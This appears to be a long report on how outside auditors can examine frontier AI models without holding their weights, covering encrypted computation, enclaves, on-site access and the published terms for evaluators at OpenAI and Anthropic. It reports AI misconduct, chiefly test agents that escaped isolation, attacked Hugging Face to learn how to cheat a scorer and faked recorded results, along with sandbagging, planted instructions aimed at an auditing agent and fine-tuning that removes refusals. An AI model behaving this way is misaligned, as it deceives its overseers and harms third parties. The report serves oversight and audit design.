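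A proof that covers only the test is of limited use in an investigation of sandbagging. A developer who fine-tunes the model for the investigation could use too few steps or unsuitable examples, then truthfully prove that the resulting model still scores badly. The proof must also cover the training to rule this out.

### Computing on shares and on encrypted numbers

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares. Working modulo 100, the developer and the auditor might hold 72 and 33 as their shares of 5, and 41 and 67 as their shares of 8. To add the numbers, each party adds its own two shares without sending anything. This gives 13 and 0, which add up to the correct sum, 13. To multiply, the parties have to exchange messages, because (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) contains the products x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which mix the two parties' shares. ReLU is harder still because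 it depends on whether a number is negative, which neither party can tell from its own share, so they have to run a comparison protocol for every value. Softmax requires comparisons, exponentials and a division.

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, and the developer computes on the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. Each encrypted number contains a little random noise, which grows slightly with each addition and much more with each multiplication. After enough successive multiplications, the developer has to run a slow refresh called bootstrapping before the noise overwhelms the value. The schemes generally used for neural networks offer only addition and multiplication, so the developer has to approximate other functions. Every transformer layer contains a softmax, which uses exp(x). For small x, this is close to (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶,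 which takes eight successive squarings to compute.

Both methods could hide the prompts and a probe's coefficients from the developer, which the proofs above do not. Linear probes and steering suit these methods well because they use little beyond additions and multiplications. SAEs suit them less well because the ReLU requires a comparison for every feature, which means 65,536 comparisons per token for an SAE with 65,536 features.

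Neither method by itself shows that the developer used the right weights. A developer could enter the weights of a safer model, and the protocol would correctly compute that model's answers. Ruling this out also requires a cryptographic commitment to the weights and a proof that the protocol used them, which adds more computation.

### Enclaves and encrypted inference in TRUCE

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares these options for private benchmarking, in which the model's owner never sees the test questions. It presents a platform on which the two parties can use a trusted third party, an enclave or the secure multi-party computation system EzPC. It reports timings for all three with H100 GPUs. EzPC ran on two machines, one for each party, connected at 24 gigabits per second.

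On Llama 2 7B, a 100-token sample took 0.0530 seconds with the trusted third party, 0.0535 seconds in the enclave and 12.3 seconds with EzPC. The enclave added about 1 per cent to the running time, while EzPC took 229 times as long as the enclave. At these rates, the full test of 5,153 samples would take under five minutes in the enclave and almost 18 hours with EzPC.

EzPC also sent about 199 TB between the machines, or 39 GB per sample, whereas the enclave needed only 26 GB for the model and the whole test set. Communication probably takes up much of EzPC's running time, because a 24-gigabit link takes 13 seconds to carry 39 GB in one direction, or half that if the traffic is split evenly between both directions. Over an ordinary one-gigabit link, each sample would take at least two and a half minutes.

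EzPC requires both parties to know the model's architecture and assumes that both follow the protocol. Rajore and colleagues note that other protocols don't assume this, but the most efficient ones do. They also expect communication overhead to keep falling, so newer systems may well improve on these 2024 figures. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still describes multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption as adding significant overhead, which in multi-party computation comes largely from communication.

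The TRUCE measurements cover only forward passes. Even ignoring the time for backward passes, a gradient-based attack with EzPC would be slow because each step tests a few hundred candidate strings. At 12.3 seconds per candidate, a step with 300 candidates takes about an hour, and 500 such steps take about three weeks.

### Hours for a test, months or years for activations

A test of 1,000 prompts, with 1,024 tokens per question and answer combined, uses 1,024,000 tokens. Training an SAE on one layer might require activations from a billion tokens. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about 9,300 seconds, or 2.6 hours, for the test and 9.1 million seconds, or 105 days, for the billion tokens. The table repeats this calculation for the other systems, assuming that each system's published average time per token stays the same. The models and hardware differ too much for a strict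 ranking.

| System | Model and hardware | Keeps secret | 1,000 prompts | A billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave in TRUCE | Llama 2 7B, one H100 | Weights and prompts | 9 minutes | 6 days |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 | Weights | 2.6 hours | 105 days |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | Neither | 4.4 hours | 179 days |
| EzPC in TRUCE | Llama 2 7B, two H100s | Weights and prompts | 35 hours | 3.9 years |
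| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, one A100 | Weights | 4.6 days | 12 years |

Proving a test of 1,000 prompts is now quite practical. A hundred H100s running FlashProve could also prove the billion-token job in about a day. But the proofs would take up 18 TB, slightly more than one layer's activations in the example model, and 24 processor threads, each checking a separate proof, would need about ten days to verify them all.

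Even then, the proof would show only that the activations were computed correctly. If the developer released them, a thief could use them to imitate the model's layers. If the developer kept them and trained the SAE itself, the proof would also have to cover that training, including a backward pass at every step.

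## Evaluators working inside the developer's premises

An auditor can avoid the overhead of encryption and proofs by working on the machines that already hold the weights. The developer provides a desk, a company laptop and an account on its internal network. In principle, all seven techniques can run this way, because the hardware can already run and train the model. The 16 TB of activations for an SAE stay inside the company, and full fine-tuning of the example model takes up a small part of a cluster that trains larger models. The auditor can also read internal documents, question engineers and perhaps borrow an SAE or a probe that the developer's researchers have already trained.

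Under its agreement with the auditor, the developer decides how long the auditor may stay, which models and tools the account can reach, whether an employee must supervise, and what the auditor may take away. Software can restrict which files leave a laptop, but an auditor can still remember that a model has 80 layers, so developers also rely on non-disclosure agreements and check the auditor's report before publication.

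Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. If the material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (specialists who try to break into a client's systems).

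Working on-site gives the auditor little privacy, because the developer runs the network and can log every prompt, probe and training file. An auditor who wants to keep a test secret so it can be reused would do better to run it in an enclave.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they worked out how to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and used it to look for ways to cheat the automated scorer.

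OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

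The investigators first had two days, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. It gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for more data. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

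The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from accessing it, so none of the seven techniques was possible on it. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the other 5 per cent, with its cyber classifiers switched off, but they describe using it to help read the records. Their findings rest on transcripts, message logs and interviews.

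Without the model, investigators could not test explanations of its behaviour, because a transcript shows only one way the run could have gone and only the reasons the model wrote down. To find out whether an agent joined the attack because other agents asked it to, an investigator with a running model could feed in the transcript up to the agent's decision, then sample 1,000 continuations with the request and 1,000 with it deleted. If the agent joined in 900 of the original continuations and 200 of the altered ones, the request would explain much of the behaviour. The investigator could also run a deception probe over the same text.

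OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what happened: which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned, collaborated and hid their actions. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, both of which METR had proposed investigating. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

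### Checking records that the developer selected

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like this can miss agents that helped plan the attack without carrying it out. After the investigators reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

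Wijk and colleagues checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but because many transcripts had gaps, they could see a little over 90 per cent of it.

The investigators had to take some things on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no signs of redaction. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or results. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but cannot rule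 it out.

The amount of text was also a problem, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents and used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, enough to process that much text once in under four minutes.

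The agents' analysis was unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking label but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Automated summaries had also lost evidence in Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs.

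OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so.

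METR took no payment apart from the credits. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The evaluators' remit did not cover the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of that investigation, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

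### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal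 what Anthropic withheld.

These terms don't settle whether METR may read activations, compute gradients or fine-tune a model. Anthropic used steering in its alignment evaluations of Mythos Preview, so access equal to that of its own staff could include steering. The ban on seeing the architecture makes such access harder to provide, because a raw activation vector reveals the model's width, and ordinary research code usually contains the number and size of the layers.

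Anthropic could get around this with tools that return only small results, such as a probe's scores or the model's answers. But it would have to build or adapt these tools first, whereas an employee without the restriction could write the code directly.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access than METR, which is in the highest of three access tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is due to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

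On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other sections of the August report, which cover misalignment and automated research. Reviewing a company's written risk assessment differs from testing the model, although access to internal systems could help with both.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, this includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table combines these terms with details quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at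 all* (2026). Its last column shows which of the seven techniques the terms clearly allow.

| Assessor | Task | Access described | Techniques clearly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, tools and computing power | Sampling |
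| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Sampling |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | None specified |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Reading activations, but no method named |

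Only Goodfire's terms explicitly include model internals, so it has the clearest access to activations of the assessors. It might use tools like its earlier SAEs for Llama. But its work also least resembles an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

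METR can set its own priorities within the training run and carry out "elicitation experiments", which are meant to bring out hidden behaviour. These sometimes involve fine-tuning, but the access OpenAI lists for METR covers only sampling and records.

Apollo Research has a broader assignment. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of their questions is whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine OpenAI's controls would be detectable. A probe would be useful because the chain of thought can leave such reasoning out. The tools and computing power that OpenAI has promised for independent testing might allow one, but the quoted terms don't mention probes.

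OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found a matching gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions.

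NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the terms fall short of the promise. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than that proposal. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

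The November announcements describe planned work, so they can't show which techniques the assessors have run since.

### Access that auditors ask for

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. Some contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would use this access themselves.

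The Hugging Face investigators had access to staff interviews and unusually detailed records of the agents' actions, but not to model internals or training data. OpenAI's November terms add access to training data and source code for some assessors. Anthropic's terms give METR broad access to internal systems but exclude the architecture, which makes work on model internals awkward.

Brundage and colleagues say that the best current practice reaches only the lowest of their four assurance levels. They recommend that leading developers move soon to the second level, at which auditors rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. The Hugging Face investigators met part of this standard by tracing messages back to transcripts instead of accepting that the data was complete. But their investigation covered a single incident, and OpenAI set the dates.

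They also complain that the terms of outside assessments are rarely public. Anthropic and OpenAI have now disclosed many of their terms, and Apollo will list the questions it could not answer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, both of which Brundage and colleagues had recommended.

The published terms leave out most white-box techniques, but not because the technology is missing. An on-site auditor doesn't need an enclave or a cryptographic proof to train a probe, and open-source tools such as vllm-lens already record and steer activations on large models. A developer would have to connect such a tool to its own serving software and give the auditor permission to use it.

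### From under a week to four months

Deep access is of limited use to auditors who have too little time. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week in 2025, but some evaluations in 2026 lasted much longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a four-week assessment, from 16 February to 16 March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In a separate exercise, whose results were published on 22 October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

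The number of people also matters. At eight hours a day, three investigators working for six days at OpenAI had about 144 person-hours. The two people who tested the monitoring system for three weeks had about 240. The blue team in AISI's sandbagging game had about the same amount and ran out of time. Apollo's six people will have about 4,000 person-hours in four months.

Computing takes up little of this time. Eight modern chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, can run the forward passes needed to collect a billion tokens of activations from the example model in about 12 hours. The forward passes for the deception probe, with 10,000 statements of 30 tokens each, take 13 seconds. Auditors need far longer to learn the developer's software, choose the test data, and check whether a probe detects deception or only a feature of the wording, such as double negatives. On a visit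 of a few days, they can do little more than run tests they prepared beforehand. With four months, they can also investigate unexpected results or repeat the same probe on each new checkpoint during training.

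## Audits that still require unrestricted weights

The main argument for giving auditors an unrestricted copy of the weights, despite the risk of theft, is that they can then work in private and without the developer's permission. On the developer's premises, an auditor can run a technique only while the developer allows it, and the developer can watch.

An audit's computations can run on a machine the auditor doesn't control, so the obstacle is mathematical only when the audit's result would itself reveal the weights. The other obstacles are engineering problems, such as tools that nobody has built, and trust problems, where one party must rely on the other not to cheat. Two 2025 projects, which developers ran on their own models with full access to the weights, help distinguish these kinds of obstacles.

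### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a near-final version to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

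OpenAI mainly trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. For biology, OpenAI also trained it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which the o3 model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 exercises that required breaking into a program or decoding a file to find a hidden string, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

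The biology training raised scores substantially. The resulting model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four SecureBio tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web access. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. The hacking training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model could break through any of five simulated networks unaided.

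OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model's capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that larger training sets, better tools or further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have produced a more capable model. They also compared their fine-tuned model with other open models that had not been fine-tuned in this way, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models.

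Outsiders reviewed the method mostly from documents. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who studies how AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols and a new test whose questions were not available online.

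SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model with benchmarks, biological design tasks and manual attacks. Outsiders can therefore measure what a fine-tuned model can do even if the developer trained it. But someone who has only read about the training can't find out whether a different method would have made the model more dangerous.

Repeating the experiment would have taken more than a copy of the weights, because Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's internal reinforcement learning software, private datasets and a great deal of computing power. An auditor working inside OpenAI with all of these could have run a stronger test than one with only the weights. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the web browser. An evaluator with a helpful-only account and a search tool might therefore have achieved much of it, although nobody could have known this before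 trying the fuller training.

### Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a suite of SAEs and related tools for all five sizes of Gemma 3, open models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce it. The stored data was more than a million times larger than the five models, which together take up about 89 GB at two bytes per weight. Transferring that data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 28 years.

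In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe training SAEs at three points in every layer: the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network and the residual stream. They also trained transcoders, which learn to produce a feed-forward network's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers can use transcoders to trace a circuit, the chain of features that leads from a prompt to the model's answer.

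Some concepts are spread over several layers, so McDougall and colleagues also built tools that read many layers at once, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features help reconstruct the output of that layer and every later one. The example model has 80 layers, so its transcoder would need 3,240 decoder matrices instead of 80. With 65,536 features per layer, these matrices would take up 3.5 TB, 25 times as much as the model. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma models, although it had the weights of all five.

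The clearest indication of the computing power required comes from the first Gemma Scope, which used about 15 per cent as much as training Gemma 2 9B and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second suite stored roughly five times as much data. An outside auditor with a copy of the weights would need the same computing power and storage, and would probably find them harder to obtain than the developer would.

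### Six audits that seem to need a copy

The same questions about mathematics, engineering and trust apply to the audits that most often seem to call for unrestricted weights.

| Audit | Main obstacle | Closest substitute | What the substitute loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in the auditor's own environments | Trust | An unfiltered training service next to the weights | Free use of the internet and of the auditor's own training software |
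| SAEs and circuits over all layers | Engineering, and mathematics if the tools leave | SAEs for a few layers, which stay with the model | Computations in the missing layers |
| Comparing the weights of two checkpoints | Engineering | Summary figures, or a comparison of activations | A free search through the weights, or changes that the test inputs don't trigger |
| Changing the architecture, pruning or quantising | Engineering | A menu of approved changes | Changes nobody thought of in advance |
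| Research whose next step depends on the last result | Trust | Work on the developer's premises | Privacy |
| Tests whose method the developer must not see | Trust | An enclave that runs hidden code | Certainty that the method stays secret, and freedom to use any operation |

### Training in the auditor's own environments

An auditor who suspects a hidden hacking ability might want to train the model on private exercises, using reinforcement learning that may change every weight. This requires very little data to pass between the auditor's exercises and the developer's servers. Suppose the model attempts each of 264 exercises 16 times, and four of its attempts at one exercise succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score for that exercise is 0.25. A simple version of reinforcement learning subtracts this average from each score, which gives 0.75 for a success and −0.25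 for a failure. The loss is minus that number times the attempt's log-probability. The auditor has to send back only one number per attempt, or 4,224 in total. At 20,000 tokens each, the transcripts of all the attempts take up about 180 MB.

Tinker's sampling and training calls could already support such a loop, though only with LoRA, which may miss larger changes. Full fine-tuning can run in an enclave at about four-fifths of its normal speed, which would raise the cost of a $1 million training run to about $1.27 million.

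Internet access is harder to provide. A model in an enclave could hide information in any search query it sends out. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation in July 2026 through a shared store of software packages. The developer could offer a saved copy of selected websites instead. This would have made little difference in the hacking experiment on gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found that browsing turned up useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Browsing contributed more in biology, where a saved copy might leave out a page the model needs.

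The main obstacle is trust, because the developer would have to let an outsider produce a more dangerous version of its model and keep the training examples private. A developer that has firmly decided to publish the weights loses little by giving auditors an early copy. But OpenAI used its results to decide whether to publish gpt-oss. If an audit shows that the weights should stay private, the developer can't be sure of getting back a copy it has handed out.

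### Circuits across every layer

Training SAEs or transcoders for every layer is an engineering problem if the work stays where the model runs. The auditor needs storage, computing power and software that can read the right points in each layer. vllm-lens reads only the residual stream, so it could not supply the feed-forward networks' inputs and outputs, which transcoders need. Some of the Gemma SAEs had a short final stage of training that required a backward pass through Gemma. McDougall and colleagues replaced the model's real activations with each SAE's reconstruction, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and adjusted the SAE to reduce the change.

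No export rule can let an auditor take away a complete, accurate set of transcoders without exposing what the model's feed-forward networks compute. A transcoder learns to do what a feed-forward network does, so a more accurate transcoder is also a better copy of that network. In a model like Llama 3 70B, the feed-forward networks contain about 80 per cent of the weights. Transcoders for all 80 layers of the example model, with 65,536 features each, would take up 172 GB, more than the model itself. A thief who obtained them would still lack the attention matrices, and a sparse approximation always introduces some error.

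Many audits need SAEs on only some of the model's layers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends this approach for finding features connected to particular behaviour, and treats circuit tracing as a separate task. Four layers of the example model would produce about 66 TB of activations from a billion tokens, compared with 1.3 PB for all 80. With only four layers, the auditor could miss a concept that appears only in the layers between them, and could not follow a chain of reasoning through the whole model.

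A developer could also reuse its SAEs from one version of a model to the next. McDougall and colleagues adapted SAEs trained on the base Gemma models to the chat versions instead of starting from scratch. But an auditor who relies on the developer's SAEs depends on the developer's choice of layers and training text.

### Comparing, pruning and redesigning models

If a developer says it changed only a model's tone, an auditor might want to subtract the old weights from the new ones. For each weight matrix, the relative size of the change is ‖W₂ − W₁‖ / ‖W₁‖, where W₁ and W₂ are the old and new versions. The example model has seven large matrices in each of its 80 layers, so the comparison produces 560 numbers, or about 1 KB. An enclave could compute them easily. A developer could also prove that they are correct with the sumcheck protocol, which needs 37 rounds for a sum over 70 billion squared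 differences.

The weight differences themselves are more sensitive. They don't reveal a closed model on their own, but anyone who has one of the two versions can use the differences to compute the other. This risk is greatest when the developer started from a public model. The developer would therefore release only summary figures, and the auditor could not search individual weights for unexpected patterns.

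An auditor could instead compare the two versions' activations on the same text. A crosscoder, an SAE trained on several sets of activations at once, can find features the versions share and features only one of them has. McDougall and colleagues mention this use, but their own crosscoders compare layers of a single model. They list whether SAEs can detect traces of fine-tuning as an open problem. The comparison also covers only the text the auditor supplies. If new training has added a password, the activations may look normal until someone types it, even though its effect on the weights is always present. However, ordinary training also changes most weights, so a raw difference in weights may show that the model changed without showing how.

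Auditors can test whether a model's safeguards survive modification by pruning it (deleting less important weights), as Che and colleagues did in one of their attacks, or by quantising it. They don't need to hold the weights to do either. An enclave could load the example model, make a four-bit copy and run tests on both, using 175 GB of memory.

Changing the architecture takes more work. For example, an auditor might remove each of a model's 80 layers in turn to see which ones the model needs in order to refuse a request. Serving software is usually optimised for a fixed design, and any change to the program in an enclave requires a new review. The parties could avoid 80 reviews by approving one program that accepts a layer number as a setting. Similar settings could cover common kinds of pruning and quantisation, but not a design the auditor thinks of only after seeing the first results.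 The auditor also can't redesign an architecture that the developer won't disclose.

### Research without a fixed plan and tests the developer must not see

Reviewing every experiment in advance would make open-ended research very slow. In OpenMined's rehearsal with GPT-2, preparing and approving one simple run took about 27 minutes with everyone on the same call. At that rate, an investigator who wanted to try 50 small experiments a day would need more than 22 hours to prepare them and get them approved.

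Software can't fully replace review because, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every possible analysis script whether its output would reveal something forbidden. The parties can limit scripts to a list of permitted operations, which rules out some analyses, or limit the size of the output, which rules out detailed results. They could also let the auditor work on the developer's premises. The auditor could then use each result to choose the next experiment without a new agreement, but would give up privacy.

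The strongest reason to give auditors a copy of the weights is to let them keep their methods secret from the developer. An auditor with the weights on a private machine can build a deception probe that the developer never sees, and use it again on the next model. An enclave that hides the auditor's code from the developer is the closest substitute, but the auditor has to trust the hardware and its host, and can use only permitted operations. Secure multi-party computation can in principle compute any function without trusted hardware, but for now it is too slow for large sparse autoencoders and long training runs.

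An auditor who held the weights would also have to protect them, so a small non-profit would need security good enough to keep out the same thieves that large companies worry about. The developer could no longer see who used the model or for what.

### How RUSI's matrix rates the risks

Developers' worry has a precedent. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

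In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published an Access–Risk Matrix that rates how much each kind of access to a closed model contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm considerably easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows three of the matrix's seven kinds of access.

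| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
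| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the agreement ends | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider access to change a model's internals the riskiest kind overall, because an adversary could add a backdoor or remove safety controls. They rate the theft risk of read access to internals as high, because someone could copy the weights directly.

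But the matrix puts reading weights and reading activations in one category, so a probe that returns two bytes per token gets the same theft rating as a download of the weight file. It also puts steering one answer and fine-tuning the whole model in one category for changing internals. If an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, there is largely no risk of tampering with the product customers use. The ratings are a good reason not to hand over the weights, but a weak reason not to let auditors run a probe or a fine-tuning job where the weights are stored.

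The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and the judgement of experts, including some from AI companies. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They call the ratings indicative and want them refined with real data from evaluations. Google, which would have to grant such access to its own models, supported the project, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

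Hurel and colleagues propose safeguards for deep access rather than a general ban on it. Auditors could access weights through enclaves and environments that block exports, and fine-tune models on isolated systems. Several of these safeguards would let an auditor do the six audits in the table without receiving a copy of the weights.

### An automated auditor in a sealed box

An AI agent could do the open-ended part of an audit inside the enclave. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model is sandbagging on any of 20 tests. The two parties agree on the agent's instructions and load the agent and the model into the enclave. The agent samples answers, trains probes, fine-tunes copies on demonstrations and uses each result to choose its next experiment. Nobody has to approve these steps, because only a fixed program can release anything from the enclave, and it releases one yes-or-no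 answer per test.

In the sandbagging game, the human team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking transcript, the experiment that later exposed its hidden ability. An agent that could run for weeks might have had time to run that experiment.

The limit on the output holds even if someone takes complete control of the agent. The example model's weights contain 1.12 trillion bits, so at 20 bits per day a thief would need about 150 million years to copy them. But the number of layers and the width together take only 21 bits, so two runs could leak both.

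A developer who can't see the agent's work may still manipulate what the agent reads. It could plant instructions to report no problems in a log, or train the model to write them. If the agent is an open model, which both parties can inspect, the developer can practise on its own copy. If one text in 1,000 fools the agent, a developer who tries 4,600 has a 99 per cent chance of finding one that works. A closed agent makes practice harder, but the developer has to accept a program it can't examine, which might leak other information through its yes-or-no answers. The parties could use five agents from different organisations and release only the majority's answer, so that at least three would have to be fooled or dishonest to change the result.

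The audited model could also mislead the agent without the developer's help. Similarly, the Hugging Face investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. The agent can reduce this risk by relying on scores and activations instead of the model's explanations where possible, but it still has to read some text.

The agent can also make honest mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and the agent detects 60 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag 30 models correctly and 95 wrongly, so about three-quarters of its flags will be false. Neither party can check a verdict that consists of a single bit. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, the human team had to present evidence that a referee could follow.

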